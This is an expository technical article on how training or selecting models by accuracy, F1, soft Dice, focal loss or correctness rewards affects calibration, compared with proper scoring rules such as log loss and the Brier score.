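# Calibration costs of training on an evaluation metric instead of a proper scoring rule

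## Predicted probabilities, evaluation metrics and training objectives

A classifier is a model that assigns a probability to each class an input might belong to. Given a photograph and the classes cat, dog and fox, it might assign 0.67 to cat, 0.24 to dog and 0.09 to fox. These three probabilities are its predictive distribution for that photograph. A language model answering a maths problem also has a predictive distribution, which covers every answer it could write.

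Developers mostly judge such models by a single number, the evaluation metric. A common choice is accuracy, the share of inputs for which the model gives the correct class the highest probability. Training a model directly for the metric often improves that number, but it may also make the probabilities worse. For example, a model can label more photographs correctly than before while its probabilities become a poorer guide to how far to trust each label.

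### From logits to cross-entropy

The last layer of a neural network produces one unrestricted number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Taking the exponential of each logit makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by 11.11 gives the probabilities above, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

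The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three changes nothing. Spreading them further apart, to 4, 2 and 0, gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Cat is still the top class, so accuracy is unchanged, but the predicted probability of a mistake falls from about a third to about an eighth. Dividing every logit by one number, the temperature, softens or sharpens the distribution without changing the top class. Temperature scaling fits that number on held-out data after training.

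Cross-entropy, also called log loss or negative log-likelihood, measures how well the predicted probabilities fit the true classes. For one input it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class, and for a dataset it is the average of these values. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. If the photograph shows a cat, a probability of 0.9 on cat gives a cross-entropy of 0.105 nats, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.605.

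The log loss on one photograph whose correct label is given a probability of 0.01 is about as large as the total for 44 photographs at 0.9. In a set of a hundred photographs all at 0.9, moving one to 0.01 raises the average loss from 0.105 to 0.150, and the average grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, however low that probability goes.

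### Metric, objective and use

Accuracy is an evaluation metric. The training objective, the quantity that the training algorithm changes the network's weights to reduce, is usually cross-entropy. People may later use the model's output in ways that depend on properties that neither the metric nor the objective captures.

Developers minimise cross-entropy but report accuracy because gradient descent cannot train on accuracy directly. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the objective. If the cat logit rises from 2.00 to 2.01, the probability of cat rises by about 0.002 and cross-entropy changes slightly, but accuracy stays the same. As Jaeger and Geiger (2023) explain in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a step-shaped function such as accuracy has a derivative at most points, but that derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it gives neither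 a direction nor a size for the next step.

Predicted probabilities can be used to decide whether to call a patient back after a screening test for a disease. Scardapane (2024), in *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland*, a textbook on neural networks, gives a table in which missing a real case has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If the patient has the disease with probability *p*, sending them home has an expected loss of 10*p*, and calling them back has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Calling them back has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 0.09.

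If a patient's true risk is 0.20, a model that predicts 0.20 leads the clinic to call the patient back, at an expected cost of 0.8. A model that predicts 0.02 leads it to send the patient home, at an expected cost of 2. Both models class this patient as healthy under the usual cut-off of 0.5, so their accuracy is identical. The difference between them matters to the clinic, but not to someone who uses only the top class.

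### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the photographs to which a calibrated model gives a 0.7 probability of cat, 70% show cats. The usual check uses only the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives its top class. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

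| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

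For the table, ECE is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.088. This model is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in every bin; in an underconfident model, accuracy would exceed confidence. ECE has several flaws, including its dependence on how the analyst chooses the bins, but most papers report it.

A low ECE does not make a model useful. If 50% of photographs show cats, 30% dogs and 20% foxes, a forecaster who always answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one photograph from another. Scardapane compares a similar forecaster, which assigns a constant probability of 0.25 to each of four equally common classes, with a two-class model that always gives the correct class a probability of 0.8. The first has an ECE of zero and a cross-entropy of 1.39 nats, while the second has an ECE of 0.2 and a cross-entropy of 0.22 nats. Cross-entropy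 rises both when probabilities fail to match frequencies and when they fail to distinguish between inputs, so it is a better overall measure of the damage than ECE.

### Three ways to train for a metric

Developers can optimize for a metric even if, like accuracy, it has no usable gradient. The mildest way is to use the metric for selection. A training run produces a series of saved versions of the network, called checkpoints, typically one per epoch (a full pass through the training data). The developer scores them on validation data, which the network has not trained on, and keeps the best. Scoring them by accuracy makes accuracy a target, even though every gradient came from cross-entropy. Choosing a learning rate or network size by a metric also makes that metric a target.

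*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) compared choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy with choosing one by validation cross-entropy. The first test used ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Averaged over ten runs, the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy classified 95.1% of test images correctly, and the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy classified 94.6% correctly. The first checkpoint also had a slightly lower cross-entropy after temperature scaling, 0.155 against 0.161, but we can't tell from these figures how the raw probabilities compared. The harm was clearer on 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 rows each, where stopping on accuracy often gave a poor cross-entropy even after temperature scaling.

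Selecting checkpoints by a metric can give worse results on that metric than selecting them by cross-entropy, depending on when training stops. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with cross-entropy on 26 tabular datasets and measured how far each chosen checkpoint fell short of the best one in its run. Their metrics included macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that combines false alarms and misses. When training ran to its full length, the shortfall at the 95th percentile was 17% for checkpoints chosen by macro-F1 and 31% for those chosen by cross-entropy. When training stopped after 20 epochs without improvement, the shortfall was 43% for macro-F1 and 34% for cross-entropy. A metric that changes in jumps can stay constant for 20 epochs while the network is still learning.

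A surrogate loss goes further because training directly minimises a smooth substitute for the metric, so the metric affects the gradient. Cross-entropy is an unusual surrogate for accuracy because it is lowest on average when the model predicts the true probabilities, which is the property that makes a scoring rule proper. Many other surrogates copy the metric's formula instead.

The Dice loss in medical imaging is an example. The task is segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of a scan as, say, tumour or background. The standard metric is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted region and the true region, divided by the sum of their sizes. The soft Dice loss replaces each pixel's predicted yes-or-no label with its predicted probability and subtracts the resulting score from one. In *Beyond scalar losses*, Lux, Berger and colleagues (2026) trained the same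 type of network with soft Dice and with cross-entropy, and in both cases kept the runs with the best validation Dice scores.

| Images | Training loss | Dice score (%) | Cross-entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal vessels | Cross-entropy | 87.54 | 0.054 | 0.004 |
| Retinal vessels | Soft Dice | 88.03 | 0.312 | 0.016 |
| Kidney tumours | Cross-entropy | 64.79 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Kidney tumours | Soft Dice | 76.62 | 0.058 | 0.003 |
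| Breast masses | Cross-entropy | 66.21 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Breast masses | Soft Dice | 64.93 | 0.057 | 0.006 |

On the retinal images, training with soft Dice instead of cross-entropy raised the Dice score by half a point but increased cross-entropy nearly sixfold. The kidney scans show why people accept worse cross-entropy. Tumours fill a tiny part of each volume, and soft Dice training raised the score by almost twelve points, although that comparison rests on one selected run for each loss. On the breast images, the Dice score did not improve, and cross-entropy still tripled. Lux and colleagues attribute the pattern to pixels that the network cannot tell apart. If 30% of these pixels are tumour, cross-entropy training gives them all a probability of 0.3, while soft Dice training pushes that probability toward 0 or 1.

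Reinforcement learning doesn't need the metric's gradient. The model samples an answer, a program or a person scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For problems with checkable answers, the standard score is the binary correctness reward, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) defines as 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Its objective for one problem is the expected reward, which is the total probability that the model puts on correct responses. This is also the expected accuracy of a sampled answer, so here the metric and the objective are the same. The objective doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong answers.

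In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's confidence through training of this kind. They trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model with eight billion parameters, on maths problems using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. They then tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy improved, and average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied less from one answer to the next.

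Higher confidence is not a fault if the model is also right more often, and plain ECE can fall during training simply because accuracy rises. Ma and colleagues therefore also used a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so the model was badly overconfident to begin with, and training on correctness made it somewhat more so. These results measure calibration, not cross-entropy, and come from a single competition's problems.

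An evaluation metric can improve while cross-entropy gets worse, even when nobody optimises for the metric. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports an experiment in which a one-billion-parameter language model trained on the same 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) 64 times. Its cross-entropy on held-out text began to rise, usually a sign that a model has started to memorise its training data, but its scores on benchmark questions kept improving.

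Cross-entropy rose and the predicted probabilities got worse even as these models improved on the measure their developers cared about. The models assigned the correct class a probability near zero more often than before, and they concentrated probability on one class at the expense of the others.

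## Proper scoring rules, and what other metrics reward

Suppose that 60% of the photographs that look like a certain blurry one show cats, 30% show dogs and 10% show foxes. The true probabilities for that photograph are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a model given only the photograph has no information that could improve on them. Whether training leads the model to report these probabilities depends on which report gets the best score.

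A scoring rule gives a number to each pair of a predictive distribution and an outcome. Write *S*(*p*, *i*) for the score of the report *p* when class *i* turns out to be correct, with higher scores better. If the true probabilities are *q*, the expected score of the report is

*S*(*p*, *q*) = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ *S*(*p*, *i*)

The rule is proper if *S*(*q*, *q*) ≥ *S*(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*, so no report scores better on average than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other report scores worse on average.

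Proper scoring rules come from weather forecasting. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest, in 1950. John McCarthy stated the general condition for such a score in 1956. The same condition matters when the forecaster is a neural network. If a training set contains ten identical inputs, eight positive and two negative, a strictly proper score is highest when the model predicts a 0.8 probability of a positive for all ten (AIhub, *Improving calibration by relating focal loss, temperature scaling, and properness*, 2024).

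### The log score and the Brier score

The log score is ln *p*ᵢ. Cross-entropy is minus its average, so minimising cross-entropy maximises the log score. The expected log score is Σ *q*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ for the report *p* and Σ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ for the true probabilities. By reporting *p*, the model therefore loses

Σᵢ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ − Σᵢ *q*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The log score is strictly proper if this loss is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. The proof needs one fact about logarithms: ln *x* ≤ *x* − 1 for every positive *x*, with equality only at *x* = 1. Setting *x* = *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ, multiplying by *q*ᵢ and adding up over the classes that can occur gives

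Σᵢ *q*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) ≤ 0

The second step holds because the true probabilities of these classes add to one, while the reported ones add to at most one. Reversing the sign shows that the KL divergence is never negative. It is zero only if *p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ for every class that can occur, which leaves no probability for any other class. If the reported probability of a class that can occur is zero, the loss is infinite.

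For the blurry photograph, reporting the true probabilities gives an expected cross-entropy of 0.898 nats. No model can go lower, because this uncertainty comes from the photograph. Any other report increases the expected cross-entropy by the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the reported ones.

The Brier score uses squared errors instead of logarithms. Let *y*ⱼ be 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. Then

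*S*(*p*, *i*) = −Σⱼ (*y*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)² = 2*p*ᵢ − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ² − 1

The Brier score's expected value is 2 Σ *q*ⱼ*p*ⱼ − Σ *p*ⱼ² − 1 for the report *p*, and Σ *q*ⱼ² − 1 for the true probabilities *q*. Subtracting the first from the second leaves Σ (*q*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)², the squared distance between the two distributions. This is zero only when *p* = *q*, so the Brier score is strictly proper too.

The two scores penalize the same mistake very differently. The Brier score of a single prediction never falls below −2, while the log score has no lower limit. If a model that reports (0.69, 0.30, 0.01) for the blurry photograph moves almost all of the remaining fox probability to cat, reporting (0.6999, 0.30, 0.0001), its expected cross-entropy rises by about 0.45 nats, but its expected Brier score falls by only 0.004.

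### The convex curve behind every proper score

The same kind of graph can describe any proper score. For a forecast with two outcomes, rain or no rain, the horizontal axis shows the true probability of rain and the vertical axis shows the expected score. The expected score of any fixed report is a straight line from its score without rain, at the left end, to its score with rain, at the right end. The line is straight because the true probability only changes the weights on these two fixed scores.

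The expected score of a forecaster who always reports the true probability forms a curve when plotted against that probability. If the rule is proper, the straight line for each fixed report stays on or below this curve and touches it where the report equals the true probability. Each line is therefore a tangent, and a curve that lies on or above all its tangents is convex, or bowl-shaped.

For the Brier score, the curve is −2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of rain. The tangent at 0.7 runs from −0.98 at *q* = 0 to −0.18 at *q* = 1, which are the Brier scores of a 70% forecast on a dry day and on a rainy day. If the true probability is 0.9, a forecaster who says 0.7 can expect −0.26, and one who says 0.9 can expect −0.18. The gap of 0.08 between the tangent and the curve is the expected score lost by reporting 0.7 instead of 0.9.

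The construction also works in reverse, so the tangents of any convex curve give a proper score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) proved that, apart from some technical conditions on infinite scores, every proper score comes from a convex curve in this way. The score is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches, because each tangent then touches the curve at a single point. With more than two classes, the curve becomes a surface and the tangents become planes. The log score comes from Σ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ, the negative of the entropy, and the Brier score from Σ *q*ᵢ² − 1.

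### Metrics that are indifferent to the probabilities

Some metrics give the top score to the true probabilities but also to many other reports. Such a metric doesn't penalize a model for reporting the true probabilities or for moving from them to another top-scoring report.

The expected value of top-class accuracy is the true probability of whichever class the model ranks first. For the blurry photograph, this is 0.60 for every report that ranks cat first, including (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Gneiting and Raftery therefore classify top-class accuracy as proper but not strictly proper. With two classes, its convex curve is a V, and each tangent touches a whole arm of the V.

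In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) build a proper score from any table of costs. The model's report determines the decision with the lowest expected cost, and the score is minus the actual cost of that decision. The score is always proper because true probabilities lead to the best decision on average, but reports that lead to the same decision always tie. For example, the screening clinic's cut-off is 1/11, so predicted risks of 0.2 and 0.6 lead to the same decision and get the same score. Accuracy is the case in which every mistake has the same cost. A strictly proper score has to combine many such tables.

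In a finite sample, chance can break the ties in favour of a worse model. *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017) describes a simulation of 400 people in which age and sex both strongly affected the probability of an event. A model that used only age classified more people correctly than one that used both, although a likelihood test identified both variables as important. With unlimited data, the model with both variables could not have been less accurate, but in this sample a few people near the 0.5 cut-off were enough to reverse the order.

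AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. According to *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012), a model has the best possible AUC exactly when it always scores a patient with a higher true risk above a patient with a lower one, whatever the scores' actual values.

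AUC therefore stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. If three patients have true risks of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, a model that assigns them 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 ranks them perfectly. The clinic with the 1/11 cut-off would call all three back, though the first patient's true risk is below the cut-off.

AUC changes in jumps, like accuracy, so developers who train for it replace it with a smooth loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair of patients. Gao and Zhou proved that the logistic and exponential versions lead to the best ranking as data grow, while the hinge loss, a popular alternative, does not always do so.

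The developer's choice of loss determines how well the scores preserve the probabilities. Setting the derivative for one pair to zero shows that, under the logistic loss, the best difference between two scores equals the difference between the patients' true log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The scores are then correct logits except for one unknown constant, which shifts every patient's risk in the same direction. Under the exponential loss, the best difference is half as large, so the probabilities would also be too soft.

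F1, the usual metric when the positive class is rare, needs a ranking and a cut-off. Let TP be the number of true positives, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of items the model labels positive plus the number that really are positive. If an item is positive with probability *s*, labelling it positive adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*s* to the numerator. This raises the ratio only if 2*s* exceeds the current F1, so the best cut-off is half the best achievable F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved this for calibrated probabilities. If the best F1 is 0.6, the model should label everything above 0.3 as positive. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best cut-off is never above 0.5.

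So the right label for one item depends on all the others. An item with a probability of 0.1 should be labelled positive if it is the most likely positive in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the cut-off is about 1/3, so the same item should be labelled negative. F1 cannot be computed by scoring each prediction separately and averaging the scores, as Bao and Sugiyama (2020) note in *Calibrated Surrogate Maximization of Linear-fractional Utility in Binary Classification*, so it is not a scoring rule.

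A model with no information about its inputs gets its best F1 by labelling everything positive. Lipton and colleagues discuss tagging medical articles with 26,853 possible subject labels. If a model has lost the features that identify a rare label, the cut-off that maximises the average F1 across labels makes it assign that label very often.

A model still doesn't need accurate probabilities to reach the best F1, provided the developer can choose the cut-off afterwards. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks items by their true probabilities is enough, given a suitable cut-off.

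### Metrics that reward distorted probabilities

F1 does more harm to calibration when the cut-off is fixed. If the software labels an item positive only above 0.5, but the best cut-off for F1 is 0.3, a model scores higher by reporting more than 0.5 for an item whose true probability is 0.4. More generally, *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that when two systems make the same number of errors, F1 is higher for the one that labels more items positive. Suppose 50 patients have a disease. One system misses 10 of them and raises 10 false alarms, while another misses none and raises 20. Both make 20 errors, but the first has an F1 of 0.80 and the second 0.83.

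Training on a smooth substitute for F1 can inflate predicted probabilities. Lee, Yang and Yoo (2021), in *A Surrogate Loss Function for Optimization of Fβ Score in Binary Classification*, propose a loss whose gradient follows that of F1. For balanced classes, it is −ln *p* on a positive item and ln(1 + *p*) on a negative one, where *p* is the predicted probability of the positive class. If the true probability is *q*, the prediction that minimizes the expected loss is *q*/(1 − 2*q*) when *q* is below one third, and 1 otherwise. A true probability of 0.3, for example, becomes 0.75.

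The linear score has a simpler flaw. It is the probability reported for the correct class, so its expected value is Σ *q*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, an average of the true probabilities weighted by the reported ones. This average is largest when all the weight is on the most probable class, so the best report for the blurry photograph is cat with certainty.

The table gives the expected value of each measure when the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

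| Report (cat, dog, fox) | Top-class accuracy | Linear score | Cross-entropy (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.460 | 0.898 | −0.540 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.336 | 1.091 | −0.661 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.592 | 1.854 | −0.777 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.600 | infinite | −0.800 |

Moving from the true probabilities to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) raises the linear score from 0.460 to 0.592 but more than doubles the cross-entropy. The linear score is the probability that an answer sampled from the model is right, so the change helps someone who samples one answer and wants it to be right. Always answering cat is right 60% of the time, compared with 46% for sampling from the true probabilities.

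The linear score appears in training under other names. When the label is a single class, Lee and colleagues write the mean absolute error between the label and the predicted probabilities as 2 minus twice the probability on the correct class, so minimising that error maximises the linear score. In reinforcement learning, the expected binary correctness reward is also the linear score, with answers in place of classes.

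Gneiting and Raftery warn that the linear score is not proper "despite its intuitive appeal". They cite José Bernardo's 1979 theorem on scores that depend only on the probability given to what happened. Under mild conditions, the only proper scores of this kind are the log score and versions of it multiplied by a constant or shifted by a term that the forecaster cannot influence. Any other such score, including the linear score, gives some forecasters a reason to misreport.

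A proper score can contain the linear score if it also penalizes concentrated reports. The Brier score is twice the linear score, minus a constant and minus Σ *p*ⱼ², which grows as the report becomes more concentrated. The spherical score, which is also strictly proper, instead divides the linear score by the square root of Σ *p*ⱼ². In both cases, the correction exactly offsets the advantage of exaggerating.

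Soft Dice, the smooth version of the overlap score in medical imaging, also favours extreme outputs. With *p*ᵢ for the predicted probability at pixel *i* and *y*ᵢ for its label, it is

2 Σ *p*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / (Σ *p*ᵢ + Σ *y*ᵢ)

This is F1 with probabilities in place of yes-or-no predictions, and the earlier argument about the cut-off also applies here. Suppose there is a large group of pixels that the network cannot tell apart, of which a share *r* are tumour. Raising the group's output by a small amount adds 2*r* times that amount per pixel to the numerator and the amount itself to the denominator. Soft Dice rises if *r* is more than half the current soft Dice score. This condition depends on the group's current output only through the overall score. The best output for the group is 1 if a small increase raises the score, and 0 otherwise. Lux and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the gradients.

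An optimum for soft Dice is thus a thresholded version of the true probabilities. *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation* (2023) concludes that training with cross-entropy and then applying a particular cut-off could produce this optimum, though the cut-off is not known in advance. *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels* (2022) proves that the best segmentations for the ordinary Dice score always lie between two thresholded versions of the true probabilities.

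Thresholding can badly distort the apparent size of a tumour. Suppose 4% of a scan is certainly tumour and every other pixel has a 0.15 probability of being tumour. The expected tumour volume is 18.4% of the scan, but the output with the best soft Dice marks only the certain pixels, for a predicted volume of 4%. It scores 0.357, compared with 0.335 for reporting the true probabilities and 0.311 for marking everything. If the uncertain pixels have a probability of 0.20 instead, the expected volume rises only to 23.2%, but the predicted volume jumps to 100% because marking the entire scan is now best, with a soft Dice of 0.377.

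Real scans are rarely so ambiguous. *Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice* (2023) proves that adding up the outputs of the best cross-entropy model always gives the correct expected volume, while the best soft Dice model can be far off. *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias* (2022) confirmed the bias in experiments and found that it grew with the uncertainty in the images. However, soft Dice gave volume estimates that varied less from case to case, and it did better on relative measures. Better networks leave less uncertainty, and simple recalibration on the training set removed much of the remaining bias under either loss.

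Focal loss distorts in the opposite direction. Its designers wanted training to concentrate on hard examples, so they multiplied the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes confident in the correct class:

−(1 − *p*)^γ ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability on the correct class. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy, and larger values give less weight to easy examples. In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved that the best report under focal loss ranks the classes in the right order, so its top class is the most likely one, but that the loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. For the blurry photograph with γ = 2, the best report is about (0.49, 0.35, 0.16). Its cross-entropy is 0.926 nats, slightly above the minimum of 0.898. The distortion is larger when one class is very likely. With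 two classes and a true probability of 0.91, for example, the best report is 0.70.

Focal loss always makes a model underconfident when the model's highest reported probability is above 0.5. When many classes share the probability, it can instead make the model overconfident. With γ = 2, the model is always overconfident if its highest reported probability is below about 0.10, unless it divides the probability equally among some classes and gives none to the rest, in which case its probabilities are exactly right.

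Unlike the linear score, focal loss preserves the information about the true probabilities. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give a formula that recovers them from the best report without changing the top class. AIhub describes the same structure as a proper loss applied after a fixed transformation that raises confidence. With two classes, that transformation is close to temperature scaling. For γ = 2, it resembles dividing the logits by a temperature between 0.33 and 0.41, which makes them 2.5 to 3 times as large.

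### Limited models and finite data

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. A real network never reaches this optimum, because it learns from a finite training set and may be unable to represent those probabilities. It is therefore reasonable to ask what properness guarantees about a trained network.

Strict propriety guarantees little for a model that cannot represent the true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Suppose one model can only report (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) for the blurry photograph and another only (0.45, 0.40, 0.15). The first loses 0.152 nats relative to the true probabilities and the second loses 0.046, so the second does better on the log score. Their squared distances from the true probabilities are 0.016 and 0.035, so the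 first does better on the Brier score. Both scores are strictly proper, but the log score penalises the first model far more heavily for giving the fox a probability of only 0.01.

A limited model can also do worse on the metric if it is trained on a proper scoring rule. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) illustrates this with an artificial dataset called Galaxy, in which positives are rare and the best achievable F1 is 67.5%. Logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy but can only draw straight boundaries, reached 56.5% with 100,000 examples. A support vector machine trained with unequal costs for the two kinds of error reached the optimum once its cut-off had been tuned. Learning the probabilities first and choosing the cut-off later is therefore good advice for a flexible model but can fail for a limited one. Galaxy was built to illustrate this problem,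 so the result is not evidence of how often it happens.

Finite data cause a different problem, because most photographs appear in a training set only once, with one label. A network flexible enough to memorise them minimises training cross-entropy by giving each photograph's label a probability of 1. The log score is still proper, but relative to the training set, in which each of these photographs always has the same label. Ferrer and Ramos stress that properness always refers to some reference distribution, and that the raw training or test sample is a poor reference for judging calibration.

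As a result, networks trained with strictly proper losses tend to be calibrated on their training data and overconfident on new data, as AIhub notes. Focal loss is improper but often gives fairly good calibration on test data, partly because its pull toward underconfidence offsets some of the overconfidence from memorisation. The two errors may not cancel, since the underconfidence depends on γ and the overconfidence depends on the network and the amount of data.

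Properness still determines which probabilities a model approaches as those limits ease. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem for models whose predictions depend on an input. Under this theorem, a loss is strictly proper if and only if the true probabilities alone minimize it for every possible relationship between inputs and outcomes. More data and a more flexible model can therefore bring a network trained with cross-entropy closer to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), whereas they bring one trained with the linear score closer to (1, 0, 0).

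Strictly proper scores can also be used to detect the overconfidence that training on them can produce. On photographs the network has never seen, the labels are fresh draws from the true probabilities. A network that has moved from 0.6 to 0.98 on the blurry photograph therefore has a worse expected cross-entropy on unseen photographs like it, even if its training loss has fallen. Its expected accuracy on them is unchanged, and its expected linear score is better.

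## How a metric can improve while cross-entropy worsens

Accuracy can rise while cross-entropy gets worse. The argument runs as follows:

1. Cross-entropy is the sum of calibration loss, which comes from stating the wrong probabilities, and refinement loss, which comes from failing to separate the outcomes.
2. A metric that depends only on the top class or the ranking can improve when refinement loss falls.
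3. The same metric does not change when calibration loss rises, as long as the top classes or the ranking stay the same.
4. If calibration loss rises by more than refinement loss falls, the metric improves and cross-entropy gets worse.

This shows only that the metric can improve while cross-entropy worsens. Whether that happens depends on how the developer trains the model and chooses the final version.

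### Calibration loss and refinement loss

To derive the sum, take all the inputs to which a model gives the same predictive distribution *p*, and let *c* be the actual shares of the classes among them. The average cross-entropy in this group is −Σ *c*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σ *c*ᵢ ln *c*ᵢ gives

−Σ *c*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ = Σ *c*ᵢ ln(*c*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) + (−Σ *c*ᵢ ln *c*ᵢ)

The first term on the right is the KL divergence between the actual shares and the stated probabilities, which is zero only if they match. The second is the entropy of the outcomes within the group, which is zero only if every input in the group belongs to the same class. Averaging each term over all groups, weighted by group size, gives the calibration loss and the refinement loss, respectively.

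Replacing every *p* with its *c* removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Refinement loss is therefore the cross-entropy that remains after perfect recalibration, and calibration loss is the amount that recalibration removes. Berta and colleagues proved that the same holds for every proper loss and that no function of the model's outputs can bring the loss below the refinement term. They trace the decomposition to Frederick Sanders, who introduced it for the Brier score in 1963, and to Jochen Bröcker, who extended it to proper scores in 2009.

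Some refinement loss is unavoidable, like the 0.898 nats for the blurry photograph. The rest arises when a model gives the same output for inputs whose true probabilities differ. Suppose two equally common kinds of photograph show a cat with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and a model outputs 0.6 for both. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its cross-entropy is 0.673 nats, whereas a model that distinguished the two kinds could reach 0.468. Recalibration cannot recover the difference, because it adjusts only the model's output, which is the same for both kinds.

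### A worked example

Two models each sort the same 100 items into two classes. Model A always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.7 and is right on 70 items. Model B always gives its chosen class 0.99 and is right on 75. Each model is right equally often whichever class it chooses.

Model A's cross-entropy is −0.70 ln 0.70 − 0.30 ln 0.30 = 0.611 nats. Its confidence equals its accuracy, so all of this is refinement loss. Model B's cross-entropy is −0.75 ln 0.99 − 0.25 ln 0.01 = 1.159 nats, and its 25 mistakes account for 1.151 of that. If its confidence were 0.75 on every answer, its cross-entropy would be −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.562 nats.

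| | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier loss | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, confidence 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.580 |
| Model B, confidence 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.159 | 0.597 | 0.562 | 0.245 | 0.745 |
| Model B recalibrated to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.188 | 0.625 |

Model B separates the classes better than A, so its refinement loss is 0.049 lower. Dividing B's logits by about 4.2 would recalibrate it and lower its cross-entropy by 0.597, all of which is calibration loss. A developer who needs only accurate labels would be right to prefer B. Someone who needs the probabilities should prefer A to B without recalibration, but the recalibrated B to both.

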